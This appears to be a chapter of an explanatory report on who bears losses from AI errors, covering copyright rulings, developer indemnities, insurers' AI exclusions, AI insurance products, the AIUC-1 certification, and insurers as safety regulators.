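The first US appeals court to consider AI training ruled against Ross Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Ross had trained a legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its database Westlaw (Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing product, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

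Madigan (2026), writing for a copyright owners' group, argues the claim in the title of *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the law wrong and did a disservice to fair use. The ruling seems narrower than Madigan's title suggests, because Ross copied from Thomson Reuters to compete with it directly, and Ross's tool did not write new text. The ruling would worry a developer that sells news summaries more than one that sells a coding assistant. It also does not bind courts in New York or California, where most of the large cases are.

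The largest pending case combines a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including one by the New York Times. In September both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide without a trial whether training the models was fair use, and by November he had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The US government filed a brief supporting fair use. The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

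At $3,000 per work, 10.8 million works would cost $32 billion. OpenAI's potential liability is probably much lower, because the law counts a compilation as a single work, so a whole newspaper issue might count as one. If Stein decides that the training was fair use, OpenAI may owe nothing for it.

### Why do developers cover copyright but not injuries?

By the end of 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and several other companies had promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. If the pharmacy's assistant wrote a leaflet that copied a page from a medical handbook and the publisher sued, the developer would hire the lawyers and pay any damages, and the 12-month cap would not apply.

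The promise has conditions. OpenAI does not pay if the customer:

- knew or should have known that the output probably infringed someone's rights;
- switched off or ignored filters, citations or other safety features;
- changed the output or combined it with other companies' products;
- had no right to use the material it put into the model.

It also excludes most trademark claims, content from third parties and products still in testing. Anthropic's exclusions are similar, but it expressly promises to cover claims over its training data.

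The exclusion for combinations could matter a great deal, because almost every deployer connects a model to its own software. Anthropic's version applies only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the combination. The pharmacy would pay if the assistant copied a handbook that the pharmacy had put in its document store, but the pharmacy's booking software would be irrelevant if Claude copied the handbook from memory.

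Developers can afford to promise to pay copyright claims against their customers partly because copyright owners mostly sue the developers instead. Developers also control the two main causes of copying, the training data and the output filters. When a model gives a wrong dose, whether someone is hurt depends more on the deployer, which decides whether to have answers checked against a dosing table or by a pharmacist. A developer that promised to pay for injuries would be covering thousands of products it had never seen, and some deployers would take less care because someone else was paying.

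That argument supports putting conditions on an indemnity, but not refusing one altogether. A developer could cover injuries up to a fixed sum if the deployer kept the safety features on and tested its product, much as developers now require customers to keep copyright filters on. Defamation would be even easier to cover, since the model itself often makes up the harmful claim. Developers have had little commercial reason to offer such cover. Corporate lawyers demanded copyright protection before they would approve the tools, but the people most at risk from wrong doses and false accusations do not negotiate the contracts.

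### What insurers have excluded

A deployer that cannot pass a loss to the developer may turn to its insurer. A general liability policy covers injuries to other people, damage to their property, and a few other harms such as defamation. It normally does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not have covered the loss caused by Air Canada's false refund rule. Businesses buy professional liability insurance for mistakes of that kind.

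Verisk, which drafts the standard policy wording for many US insurers, issued three exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage, defamation and similar harms that arise from generative AI. The second removes only the cover for defamation and similar harms, and the third applies to policies that cover a company's products and finished work. Insurers can choose whether to add these exclusions, so a deployer needs to check its own policy, especially at renewal.

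W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, wrote a broader exclusion for professional liability and for policies that protect company directors. It applies to almost any use of AI, by anyone. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also sought regulators' permission for AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at the time.

Exclusions this broad could apply to losses that have little to do with AI. If a pharmacist gave the wrong medicine after reading a model-written summary, the insurer could argue that the injury arose from AI, even though the pharmacist should have checked the prescription. Courts usually interpret unclear exclusions in the customer's favour, but the customer may have to sue first.

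Other insurers do cover AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the startup Armilla and several insurers at Lloyd's of London began to sell cover for legal claims over AI errors. Whether Armilla's policy pays depends on a fall in the AI's performance. If a chatbot answered 95% of questions correctly when Armilla assessed it and only 85% later, the policy could pay. It might not pay for an equally harmful wrong answer from a chatbot that was still right 95% of the time.

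### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, links insurance to testing. In 2025 it introduced AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for AI agents that covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

An outside auditor checks the company's policies and records, for example who can stop an agent and what happens after an incident. Testers also attack the agent, trying to make it leak data, invent answers or use its tools without permission. The certificate lasts a year, and testers repeat the attacks at least every three months. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not include such attacks.

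The results help insurers decide whether to cover the agent and how much to charge. AIUC has advertised cover of up to $50 million for losses from hallucinations, data leaks and other failures. In February 2026, the voice-agent company ElevenLabs announced a policy based on the certificate, after testing with more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

As a rough statistical rule, an agent that passes *n* independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. An agent that passed all 5,000 tests could therefore fail up to 0.06% of the time, or 600 times in a million similar attacks. Passing the tests is also little evidence about how the agent would handle attacks that nobody thought to try.

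AIUC wrote the standard and earns money when companies buy the insurance, so it has a reason to make certificates easy to get. But insurers lose money if certified agents cause too many claims, whereas an ordinary auditor gets its fee either way. AIUC's incentive to be strict therefore depends on how much of each loss it bears itself rather than passing to the insurers behind it. No payout under one of its policies appears to be public, so outsiders can't yet judge how readily the policies pay out.

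### A $1 million loss

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant causes $1 million of damage and a court orders the pharmacy to pay. The pharmacy paid the developer $60,000 over the previous year, and the developer did not breach the contract. The pharmacy's general policy has a limit of $1 million and no exclusion for medical services. Its AI policy has a limit of $500,000 and covers injuries and financial losses from wrong answers, but not copyright. The table leaves out legal fees and deductibles.

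| What happened | Developer pays | General policy pays | AI policy pays | Pharmacy pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose; general policy has no AI exclusion | $0 | $1 million | $0 | $0 |
| Overdose; general policy excludes AI | $0 | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Overdose; general policy excludes AI, and there is no AI policy | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1 million |
| Wrong refund terms for thousands of customers | $0 | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
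| Copied handbook, filters left on | $1 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Copied handbook, filters switched off | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1 million |

Even if the pharmacy proved that the developer had broken the contract, the cap would limit its recovery to $60,000, or 6% of the loss. An AI policy like Armilla's might pay nothing for the overdose if the assistant was still as accurate as when the insurer assessed it. If the pharmacy is uninsured and goes bankrupt, the daughter may be left with only a claim against the developer.

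### Can insurers act as regulators?

Insurers have improved safety before. In the nineteenth century, Hartford Steam Boiler sent inspectors to the factories it insured because exploding boilers cost it money. After heavy losses from ransomware in 2020 and 2021, many cyber insurers refused to cover companies that did not require a second proof of identity at login. An insurer can make such a demand within months, while a legislature may take years. An insurer could similarly refuse to cover an AI medical assistant that had no dosing table.

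To do this well, an insurer needs to know which precautions reduce claims. Boilers exploded often and in similar ways, so Hartford's inspectors could learn what to look for. AI insurers have few claims to study. Companies settle many lawsuits in secret, as Character.AI did, and developers replace models before anyone has years of data on them.

Rare, large losses are especially hard to price. Suppose an insurer has covered 1,000 companies for a year without a $10 million claim. By the same rule of three, the yearly chance of such a claim could be anywhere from near zero to 0.3%, so a fair premium could range from almost nothing to $30,000 per company. If the insurer guesses high, careful companies will not buy the policy, and if it guesses low, one bad year could wipe out its profits.

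Losses are harder to insure when deployers share a model. If an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year, it expects to pay an average of $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million in a year. But if all the deployers use one model and the same fault hits them together, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. An insurer that collected $12 million a year would need about 83 years of premiums to cover that loss.

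Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a fault that hit thousands of companies at once. The largest developers already have trouble buying enough cover. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, a fifth of the amount of the *Bartz* settlement, although one of the newspaper's sources thought the cover was much lower.

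An insurer also cares only about harms that lead to claims. It has good reason to worry about an overdose, but much less reason to worry about an altered photograph that the woman in it never discovers, or a harm for which the law gives no right to compensation. Most of its customers are deployers, so it can require a dosing table but cannot make the developer retrain the model. It could charge more to insure products built on less reliable models, which would put some pressure on developers if enough deployers bought insurance.

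Insurers are more likely to improve safety for frequent, moderate losses, such as wrong refund terms or small data leaks, than for the disasters that most safety frameworks address. Even for moderate losses, better data would help. Verisk already pools insurers' claims records for other kinds of insurance and uses them to estimate future losses. It could do the same for AI, but insurers get no record of what an AI loss would have cost when the policy excludes AI.
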